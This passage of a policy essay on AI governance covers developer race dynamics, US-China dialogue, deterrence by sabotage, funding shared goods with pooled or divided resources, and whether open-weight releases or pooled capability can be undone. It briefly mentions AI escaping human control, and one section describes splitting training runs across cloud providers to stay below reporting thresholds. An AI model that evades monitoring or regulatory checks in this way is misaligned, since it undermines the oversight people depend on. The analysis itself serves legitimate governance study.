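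These decisions count against the bleakest reading of the race model, in which no leading developer ever gives up ground alone, because two of them did. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and six weeks is a short wait. The decisions are therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it, the case Anthropic had in mind when it changed its policy in February. It is also unclear how much of the restraint was for the public's benefit. KTVU lists break-ins at other organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all of which came to light between July and September. After such disclosures, a company might well stop to fix its security for purely selfish reasons.

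On its own, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one. For a law that would also bind its competitors, Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A company would behave this way if it preferred a slower race but feared falling behind by slowing alone. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure wide compliance.

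OpenAI's November statement says that the company increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs have comparable standards, the same fear that leads a developer to hurry when it assumes the worst of its rival. It proposes capability thresholds that no developer should pass without showing that its safeguards are sufficient, starting with whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. OpenAI favours measuring progress with perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests, and it has begun to publish its own perplexity results. In the race model, revealing capability can make rivals cut more corners, but it could still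 be worth doing if it helps them reach an agreement, because nobody can enforce a threshold without a common measure.

Statements like these are the best evidence that developers move faster than they would choose to move together, but they come from interested parties. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, and common thresholds might favor them over a challenger. The pace developers and states would choose jointly is also uncertain. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, whereas Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build AI first would then no longer apply, but he would still have his other reasons, that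 AI brings great benefits and that careful developers can build it safely.

### Whether competition can raise standards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also believes that competition can make companies safer, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, gains recruits, customers or good press from it, and so gives its rivals a reason to copy it. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

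The race model can be extended to include such a reward. Take the two fully hostile teams (µ = 1) that know nobody's capability, and suppose that complete safety earns a team an extra 0.1 in recruits and customers whether or not it wins, with partial safety earning a proportionate share. Each team then raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%. Neither team has to trust the other, but the reward has to come from people who can tell which team is safer.

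Embedded evaluators are the best example so far. Anthropic made its commitment alone, and OpenAI soon matched it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to employees' since mid-October. Thezvi objects that the labs have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If so, competition has done more to spread the promise of full access than to provide it, as one would expect when outsiders can see the announcement but not the terms of access.

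Delay is harder to spread this way, because a rival can profit from not copying it. A few hours after Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI responded by proposing common limits, not by announcing a delay of its own. Amodei also concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one on safety and one on capability, and considers this a bad trade-off because the safety standard at "the top" is still far too low. Even someone who rates Anthropic's standards more highly has to weigh the gains from better practices against the time lost to faster progress.

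### Rival states

Governments could in principle impose limits that companies won't accept alone, but a government that expects a rival state to press ahead has the same reason to hesitate. The United States and China took a first step at a summit in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November. The White House also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither state accepted any limit on what it may build. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, that he wants "to leave it exactly where it is", and reports him saying that China takes the same position. President Xi, by contrast, spoke about keeping AI under human control.

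Even a hotline requires preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says in the same article that the summit may already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. He thinks America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, that would be a short lead between hostile teams. Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had been launched and that the two sides were still establishing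 the channel.

States might instead restrain one another by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals stand to lose either way, because an AI that escapes control endangers everyone and one that obeys its makers could let them dominate every other state. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects such sabotage gains little by trying. If this worked, it would cap the most dangerous capability without anyone having to pool it or sign a treaty.

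The main objection to deterrence is that rivals have to act before they know what they are facing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, but a bid for superintelligence may look much like ordinary commercial research, and outsiders may not detect a crucial advance in software. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival achieved dominance, and would lose 40 from sabotaging the rival and the aftermath. It should sabotage the rival when it thinks the chance of dominance is above 40%. If its spies estimate that chance at 50% for a harmless project, it starts a needless conflict, and if they estimate it at 30% for a real bid, it lets the bid go ahead. A clear and visible line would reduce both errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out how they would escalate. But the rivals would have to agree on where that line lies and let each other check who has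 crossed it, so deterrence would still require much of the cooperation it was meant to replace.

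## Paying for what everyone values: pooled against divided resources

Separate owners of AI may want contributions from one another as well as restraint, because they value some things that none of them would pay for alone. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty or to factory farming, and it benefits each of them no matter who pays. Each person therefore has a reason to free ride by leaving others to pay. Governments today deal with this mostly by taxing people, and Roy's case for pooling depends on taxation failing to solve the problem.

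Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. He wrote in 1962 that relieving poverty benefited him equally whether he or someone else paid for it, and that people might all be willing to contribute if they knew everyone else would. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named the problem in *Moral public goods*.

Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants together. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving away $1 is worth one cent to the giver. If all thousand nobles give $1, each gets the equivalent of $10 for the $1 they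 gave.

A tax could bring this about. If it takes a share *t* of each noble's income and divides the money among the peasants, each noble's welfare changes by ln(1 − *t*) + ln(1 + 10*t*). The change is positive at any rate below 90% and largest at 45%. Christiano likewise thinks the argument supports redistribution of around 50%, but not of 99%.

### Ten billion owners and one shared good

Forethought, a research organisation, applies the same reasoning to a future in which AI has made people extremely rich. People in its model can buy three goods. "Basics" are food, shelter and personal luxuries, which matter a great deal at first and then less and less. "Self-sims", or simulations of oneself, stand for anything that only one person values. "Consensium" stands for whatever everyone values, perhaps new civilisations full of flourishing people. If *x* and *y* are a person's own basics and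 self-sims, and *g* is all the consensium in the world, that person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Each good costs $1 a unit, and the world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Forethought chose these figures only for illustration.

A single ruler who owns everything compares what the next dollar would add if spent on each good. A dollar spent on self-sims always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on consensium always adds 5 × 10⁻¹², so the ruler never buys consensium. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest on self-sims.

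Dividing the money equally gives each person $10,000 but changes none of these comparisons. Each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims, and nobody buys consensium.

Now suppose the owners can make a binding agreement under which each spends a dollar on consensium only if all the others do too. Each person's dollar then brings $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 0.05 to that person (10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹²). That is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so they stop buying self-sims. They also cut spending on basics to $100, the point at which 1/(2√*x*) equals 0.05. The remaining $9,900 from each person goes to consensium, for a total of $99 trillion.

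Forethought compares these three arrangements. Roy's proposal would add a fourth, a pool whose managers faithfully maximise the sum of everyone's utility. A dollar of consensium adds 0.05 to that sum because it counts once for each of the 10 billion people who value it, while a dollar of self-sims adds 0.025 because only one person values it. Like the coordinated owners, the managers would therefore spend $100 on basics for each person, at which point another dollar's worth would add only 0.05, and the other $99 trillion on consensium.

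| Arrangement | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion for the ruler, 0 for others |
| Owners without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 each |
| Owners with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 each |
| Faithful pool | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 each |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma with 10 billion players. Coordination nearly doubles everyone's utility, but an owner who secretly kept their $10,000 while the others paid would have a utility of about 755.

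The result also depends on the number of people involved. Since each person values self-sims five billion times as much as consensium, an agreement among fewer than five billion people would fund no consensium. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. How a pool is spent depends on how many people's values the managers count, not on how many people could run the machines. If they counted only four billion people, a dollar of consensium would add 0.02 to the sum, and they would buy self-sims instead. A small ruling group that counted only its own members would spend the pool much as a single ruler would.

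### Taxing owners or holding the resources for them

A government could coordinate spending without a contract. It could let everyone own their share, tax each person $9,900 and spend the money on consensium. The outcome would be the same as under a faithful pool, whose managers hold everything from the start and give each person $100 of basics. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer a pool if taxation works. The choice depends on whether it is easier to keep the managers faithful or to collect the tax.

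Neither the tax nor the pool has to work perfectly. Suppose some owners hide their wealth and the government collects the tax from only a share *c* of the population. Each taxpayer then has a utility of 10 + 495*c*, which exceeds the 260 they would get without coordination as long as *c* is above about 51%. A pool has a similar margin, because ordinary people remain better off than they would be without coordination until the managers divert $49 trillion for themselves. But a pool's failure is likely to go further, because managers who can take $49 trillion unpunished can probably take the rest, whereas owners who evade a tax keep only their own shares.

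Both arrangements also need someone to know what people value. If everyone valued consensium at 10⁻¹² a dollar, one fifth of the assumed figure, they would be better off spending their money privately. Spending $99 trillion on consensium anyway would leave each person with a utility of 109 instead of 260. A vote might prevent this mistake under either arrangement. If it did not, owners of divided resources could still resist a tax they thought absurd, while people under pooling would have no resources to withhold. But owners could also free ride by resisting a tax that would benefit everyone.

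### Preferences that change the ranking

The model assumes people never tire of self-sims or consensium. Forethought considers this plausible for very rich people, who would soon satisfy their other wants, but is quite unsure and works through several alternatives. The table shows the share of all resources that would go to the shared good under each, using simple numbers in Forethought's formulas. The second and third rows describe a society of 100 people, and the third assumes they have 1,000 units of resources in total.

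| What people want | One ruler | Owners without coordination | Owners with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns to both goods: √*x* + ½√*g* | 20% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Private wants that one unit satisfies: min(1, *x*) + 0.005*g* | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| A fixed 5% of spending on the shared good | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With diminishing returns, a single ruler puts far more resources into the shared good than a hundred owners acting separately, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than a hundred people's. If the owners can coordinate, they contribute even more than the ruler. In such a society, distributing capability without any means of coordinating would be the worst choice for the shared good.

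When private wants are satiable, the ruler spends more on the shared good than even coordinated owners do. The ruler buys one unit for private use and spends the other 999 on the shared good, while the owners first buy a unit each and spend the remaining 900. This ranking holds only if each person values the shared good at less than 0.01 a unit. Above that, coordinated owners would spend everything on it, because the 100 units they could fund by each giving up a private unit would be worth more to each of them than that private unit. Spending more on the shared good can also leave most people worse off. Each owner has a utility of 5.5 when everyone gets a private unit, but everyone except the ruler has just under 5 when the ruler controls all the resources.

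If people always spend a fixed share of their money on shared goods, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth affects the total spent on them. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, since they rarely give a larger share of their income to charity after learning that charities are more effective than they had thought. But such people care about how much they personally give, not how much of the good exists, so for them it is not really a public good.

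Forethought also considers a reason why a ruler in the original model might fund consensium after all. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that, if reality contains vast numbers of minds that reason alike, one mind's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. A ruler who buys $1 of consensium can then expect many distant minds to do the same, and the ruler values the consensium those minds buy but not their self-sims. Anyone who reasons this way has little reason to free ride, and the distribution of power on Earth matters much less. But the argument depends on a disputed decision theory and on the belief that one's choices correlate with those of distant minds, so it would be rash to rely on it persuading an actual ruler.

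A shared good may also appeal to only part of humanity. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar spent on self-sims at 1, on the nation at 0.01 and on consensium at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists each give a dollar to the nation, the nationalist values the total at 10 million. If all 10 billion people each give a dollar to consensium, the nationalist values that total at only 1 million, and so prefers the smaller coalition. Pooling would not correct this, because managers who added up utilities would make the same comparison and also fund the national good. Coordination can also fund something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, if enough people want it.

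### Why voluntary contracts may fail

Researchers at Forethought at first expected advanced AI to solve the funding problem by making deals easy to make and commitments credible. They became doubtful after examining the contracts people might use.

An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, nobody can free ride, because any refusal cancels the deal. But a single mistake cancels it too, and among 10 billion people someone would almost certainly make one.

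Lowering the threshold lets the contract take effect despite some refusals, but it brings back free riding. In Forethought's example, each of 1,000 people can pledge $1 to consensium, which they value at 1% as much as their own self-sims. The contract takes effect if at least 900 sign, and everyone then gets $9 worth of benefit, whether or not they signed. If exactly 899 others sign, a person's signature triggers the contract and brings them a net gain of $8. If 900 or more others sign, the person would be better off keeping the dollar. Forethought calculates that the expected gain and loss from signing are equal when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then takes effect only about 33% of the time. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium.

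Larger groups do better if each person's valuation stays the same, because the gains grow with the number of people who pay. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001% as much, the chance of success falls to 0.001%, although each person would get $900 worth of benefit for $1.

A dominant assurance contract also pays signers a small bonus if too few people sign. This makes signing safer but does not reduce the main temptation to free ride. People free ride because they hope the contract will succeed without them, and signers get the bonus only if it fails.

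Quadratic funding uses a matching fund to reward projects with many supporters. The fund's managers add up the square roots of the contributions, square the result and top up the project to that amount. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the fund. Forethought objects that someone has to supply this money, probably a government through taxes. In its model, if 10 billion people gave equal amounts towards $99 trillion of consensium, their contributions would total only $9,900. The matching fund would have to provide the rest, although quadratic funding could still help people decide what to fund.

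*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which sets out quadratic funding, identifies collusion and fraud as the mechanism's central weaknesses. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) works through the case of two people who each have a project and some money to invest. If each has $100 and they split it equally between the two projects, each project gets (2√50)², or $200, so the matching fund doubles each person's money. If only one keeps the bargain, that person's project gets $50 and they lose the other $50. The risk of betrayal discourages collusion, as does a limited matching fund, which leaves less to gain. AI agents that could bind one another to such deals would remove the risk of betrayal.

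People with advanced technology might also find new ways to free ride. If Forethought's contract designers could predict perfectly who would accept a deal, they could invite only those people and require all of them to sign. Anyone who expected this could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, and so avoid the invitation and let others pay. The designers could try to prevent this by promising to include everyone who had ever cared, but they would have to verify what people used to value and commit to the promise before anyone changed their values.

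Voluntary funding may still be possible. Forethought cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that voluntary schemes can't guarantee that everyone contributes to a good that benefits everyone, but the proof covers only some kinds of one-shot scheme. Forethought spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid. It is fairly pessimistic about social pressure, which probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands.

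Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one or a few governments able to tax people for the shared goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. Christiano also thinks public funding requires coercion, although some taxpayers will then pay for things they do not value.

This only partly supports Roy. The difficulties with contracts are a good reason to doubt that separate owners could repair the damage by agreement alone. But taxation would repair it completely in the model, so Roy has to show that governments could not collect the tax. That is possible if owners' wealth and intelligence grow together until the owners can hide from the tax authorities or overpower them. It is much less likely if the government also has highly capable AI and starts taxing owners before any of them has pulled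 far ahead.

### Cash or a common fund

Economists have tested parts of Roy's comparison with a donor who aids a poor community by paying into a common fund instead of handing out cash.

*The Value of Decentralized Decision-Making* (Giné, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 240 villages in Telangana, India, either to have irrigation channels built or to receive the same budget as cash, divided among the farmers to spend as they wished. Only 20% of the cash villages built any channels, which the researchers interpret as evidence of serious barriers to collective action. The draft is preliminary, and the figure alone does not show that the other villages made a mistake, since some farmers may have had better uses for the money.

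A larger trial in Kenya shows why people may fail to pool money even when someone can collect it. Walker (2018), in *Informal Taxation Responses to Cash Transfers*, studied a programme in 653 villages. In some of them, chosen at random, the charity GiveDirectly gave every household with a thatched roof about $1,000, or roughly 75% of its annual spending. Village leaders in the area regularly collect contributions for wells, roads and schools, and enforce them through social pressure. They normally ask for more when a household's income rises.

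This time they did not. Walker's *How do household contributions to public goods respond to cash transfers?* reports surveys of more than 7,000 households and 800 leaders, conducted on average a year and a half after the first payments. Recipients paid only 14 Kenyan shillings more in informal taxes than similar households in other villages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If leaders had treated the cash like earned income, the increase would have been about 165 shillings. The villages that received cash did not build more public projects either.

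The villages had useful things to build. According to Walker, 45% of households relied mainly on unprotected water, and protecting a spring cost about $600. Taxing the transfers at the average informal rate would have raised about $545 per village. But the leaders knew who had received the money and apparently exempted them because they were poor, though Walker could not fully separate this motive from a reluctance to tax temporary income. Either way, the villages had a working way to collect money and their leaders decided not to use it, so this is not plainly a coordination failure. For AI, it suggests that a government's power to tax owners will fund shared goods only if officials are also willing to use it.

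The same programme had large benefits without any common fund. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected data on more than 100,000 births and found that the cash reduced deaths before age one by 48%. Mothers worked less around the time of birth, had better health and nutrition, and gave birth in hospital more often. The extra hospital births were mainly among families living near a hospital, so the cash partly helped people use a shared good that already existed. But deaths also fell sharply far from hospitals, where hospital use rose little. A donor who spent the whole budget on a spring or a road would have forgone these benefits. Since the trial compared cash with no cash, it cannot show whether an equally expensive public project would have saved more lives.

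Poor people may still prefer shared spending to cash. Brookings' *What do poor people think about direct cash transfers?* reports a 2018 survey of about 3,800 people in rural Bihar, India. Only 13% chose cash for the poor over public health and nutrition services for children, and 35% chose it over better roads. Center for Global Development's *Do the Poor Want Cash Transfers or Public Services?* (2019) objects that the researchers never told respondents how much health care or road repair the same money would buy. Respondents may only have meant that they wanted a government that works.

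Two differences between AI capability and village aid help Roy's case, because they suggest that collecting contributions afterwards would be harder with AI than in Kenya. First, a household that receives $1,000 spends most of it and never becomes powerful enough to defy the village leaders, whereas an owner in Roy's story can reinvest until no one can make them pay. Second, villagers know their neighbours and can shame those who don't contribute, while billions of AI owners would mostly be strangers. A third difference weakens Roy's case. A donor is outside the village and has little to gain from keeping the fund, but the managers of an AI pool could use it to enrich themselves or to rule everyone else.

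## Which choice can be undone: releasing capability or holding it

The argument for pooling AI capability rests on the assumption that only pooling can be undone. Giving out cash is different, because a charity that regrets it can pay into a common fund the next year.

### What people can take back

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, explains what a developer gives up by publishing a model's parameters. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Publication ends all of this permanently, because anyone can copy the parameters, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines. Nobody can make a training technique secret again either, once thousands of engineers have learned it.

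But AI capability also includes the computing power to run a model at scale, and that is easier to take back. A cloud company can end a contract, and a government can block chip sales or cut the electricity to a data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that publishing a model does not by itself spread capability on a large scale, because most people cannot afford the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives an example from a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The parameters of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips.

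This barrier gets lower as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year. The price of performance comparable to GPT-4 has also fallen, from about $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) three years ago to about $0.40 now, according to Mozilla findings reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Control over chips still limits how much AI someone can run, but any given level of ability needs less hardware each year. That control also depends on local authority, so stopping people from running a released model in twenty countries requires all twenty governments to be willing to act.

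### How much of a lead a pool would hold

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference on its combined capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking skills was somewhat longer. In July, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these longer tests and treats them as weaker evidence. It also cautions that the results do not show whether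 open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April.

Newer figures are similar. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general capability on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their real lead could be longer.

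A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

If the leading labs formed a pool at the end of 2026, it would have a great deal of computing power and a head start of perhaps three to seven months over open models. It would not control the capability already in circulation, which RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes as widely distributed and largely uncontrolled. To keep its head start for longer, the pool would have to recruit or stop the Chinese and American companies that publish their models.

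### Training without a single data centre

Governments could try to stop outsiders from catching up by watching for large training runs, which are hard to hide when they take place at one site. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest in mid-2025 used well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 homes. But developers have found ways to spread the work out by training several copies of a model on different parts of the data and regularly combining what the copies have learned. This step used to require very fast connections within a data centre. Newer methods often cut the communication by a factor of up to 500, which could make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

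Kryś and colleagues use "distributed training" to mean training that one organisation coordinates across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. It mainly helps large companies get round local shortages of electricity, and does not distribute capability. Decentralised training, in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge, is a bigger threat to control. The machines coordinate directly with one another and carry on when some of them fail, so there is no obvious way to shut the training down. No project had become fully decentralised by mid-2025. Startups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size.

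The same methods could help developers avoid regulation. A company planning a training run ten times larger than a reporting threshold could split it into eleven jobs at different cloud providers, each below the threshold. The providers would have to share information to notice the split. They might also see little traffic between the jobs, since the model copies in one decentralised run synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

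None of this reduces the total computing power that training requires. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any useful technique and stay ahead, and they think chip export controls will remain relevant. Outsiders may become harder to monitor well before they can catch up with the leaders.

### What waiting is worth

The case for holding capability is that it preserves an option. An example with illustrative numbers shows when that option is worth its risks. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that pooling will prove necessary, but nobody will know whether it is until after the choice. Every good outcome is worth 1.

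If people distribute capability, there is a 0.7 chance that pooling proves unnecessary, an outcome worth 1. If pooling proves necessary, they try to pool capability again, with a 0.2 chance of success. Success is also worth 1, and failure is worth 0. The expected value of distribution is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Pooling capability carries a chance *q* that the holders seize it, an outcome worth 0. If they don't, there is a 0.3 chance that the pool proves necessary, which is worth 1. If it proves unnecessary, the holders have a 0.8 chance of releasing the capability, which is also worth 1, while failing to release it is worth 0.5. The expected value of pooling is therefore (1 − *q*) × [0.3 + 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5)], or 0.93(1 − *q*), which is higher than that of distribution only if *q* is below about 18%.

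| Change to the example | Distribution | Pooling, if nobody seizes it | Pooling wins if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.93 | 18% |
| Pooling again works with chance 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 5% |
| Pooling proves necessary with chance 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 37% |
| Pooling proves necessary with chance 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Never wins |
| Holders release an unneeded pool with chance 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | Never wins |

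The last row matters most for the argument. If releasing an unneeded pool is as unlikely as pooling again after distribution, pooling is the worse choice even with no risk of a seizure.

### One release is enough

A pool with several holders faces another problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. Such steps therefore happen too often, even if everyone means well. Suppose five holders each have a full copy of a model that should stay private, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten holders, it is about 65%.

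In the example above, a 41% chance of wrongful release whenever pooling is necessary would lower the score for pooling from 0.93 to 0.83. Pooling would then be the better choice only if *q* were below about 9%. The risk is smaller if the holders tend to make the same mistakes.

Voting also helps, provided that no holder can publish alone. If three of the five must agree, the chance of a wrongful release falls below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would nearly eliminate that risk, but would make it easier to block a justified release. If each holder had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block the release would be 41%. A voting rule also does not restrain companies outside the pool.

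### Power may be harder to recall than a model

Defenders of distribution can reply that holding capability is harder to undo than releasing it. A published model stays public forever, but better ones overtake it within months. Holders of the best AI, however, can become more powerful over time, because they can use it to earn money, build more computing power and protect their position. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shares Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton and warns that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone, with "no opportunities for exit".

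Rulers have given up power before, often because they depended on soldiers, workers and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. Holders whose AI could do those people's work would depend on them much less. The example above assumes that nobody can reverse a seizure. If outsiders had a 20% chance of restoring the pool, the threshold for *q* would rise only from 18% to about 23%.

This objection undermines the claim that pooling is the cautious default. Publication certainly cannot be undone, but pooling might also become irreversible, and the consequences would then be worse. Release is still not safe, because some harmful knowledge stays harmful after the model that revealed it is obsolete.

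### Whether capability gaps last

How long a pool's holders could stay ahead depends partly on what they are ahead at. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a leading developer that spends exponentially more on training with one that has a small, fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and shared methods, so their effective computing power grows exponentially, but the leader's grows faster, by a factor of *bᵗ* over *t* years compared with *aᵗ* for the other, where *b* > *a* > 1.

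If performance has an upper limit, such as a 100% success rate, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the same limit. If performance has no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Taking the logarithm twice turns the exponential difference between the two developers into a constant one, so performance that grows at that rate or faster leaves a lasting gap.

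Suppose both developers start with a 16% error rate on a fixed task and can complete tasks that take a person one hour. The leader halves its error rate every year, and the other developer every two years. Each time a developer's error rate halves, the length of task it can complete doubles.

| Years | Leader's error rate | Other's error rate | Leader's task length | Other's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
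| 0 | 16% | 16% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1,024 hours | 32 hours |

The gap in error rates peaks at 4 percentage points and then almost disappears, while the gap in task length keeps growing. Both measures are valid, and which one matters depends on what the user needs. The cheaper model will soon be good enough for someone who only needs the fixed task done, just as any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, but someone who wants to automate ever longer projects will keep paying for the leader's model.

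The harm from some dangerous capabilities can also level off past a threshold, while the harm from others can keep growing as models improve. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm from guiding a novice through a biological protocol may come once a model can do it reliably. Many developers could eventually reach that threshold, and restrictions on computing power would only delay them. The number of targets an attacker can hit, however, may keep rising with capability. In a winner-take-all contest, even a tiny lead can be decisive.

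The theory describes the long run, and convergence could take many years. A recent estimate also suggests that open models are catching up on a measure where the theory predicts a lasting gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimates that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. One likely reason for the faster growth is that the companies behind the best open models do not have fixed budgets. Mozilla advocates open models, so its estimate needs independent confirmation.

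If the theory is broadly right, it poses a problem for the pooling argument. A pool would delay the spread of capabilities that have a ceiling but not prevent it. It could keep its lead in capabilities without a ceiling, but those would also make the people who control the pool hardest to remove.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals might avoid a lasting imbalance by agreeing to share power before any of them knows who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

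Forethought assumes that each state values resources logarithmically, so growing from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as growing from 100 to 1,000. Under that assumption, an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 (√(10,000 × 1)), and the deal gives each state 5,000. But a state that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, and would have no reason to agree. The case for agreement depends on how much the states fear losing.

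Agreement also depends on timing. If one state came to believe it had a 95% chance of winning, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 units and reject an equal split. It might still accept 7,000, leaving 3,000 for its rival. Forethought calculates that both states would accept an equal split only while each has between roughly an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

Enforcement is the main difficulty, because a state that becomes sure of winning has a strong reason to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, inspect each other and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each side can see what the other has and no single violation is decisive, and a secret advance could undermine both conditions. The two sides could also jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the agreement. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would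 work, but is more hopeful than not.

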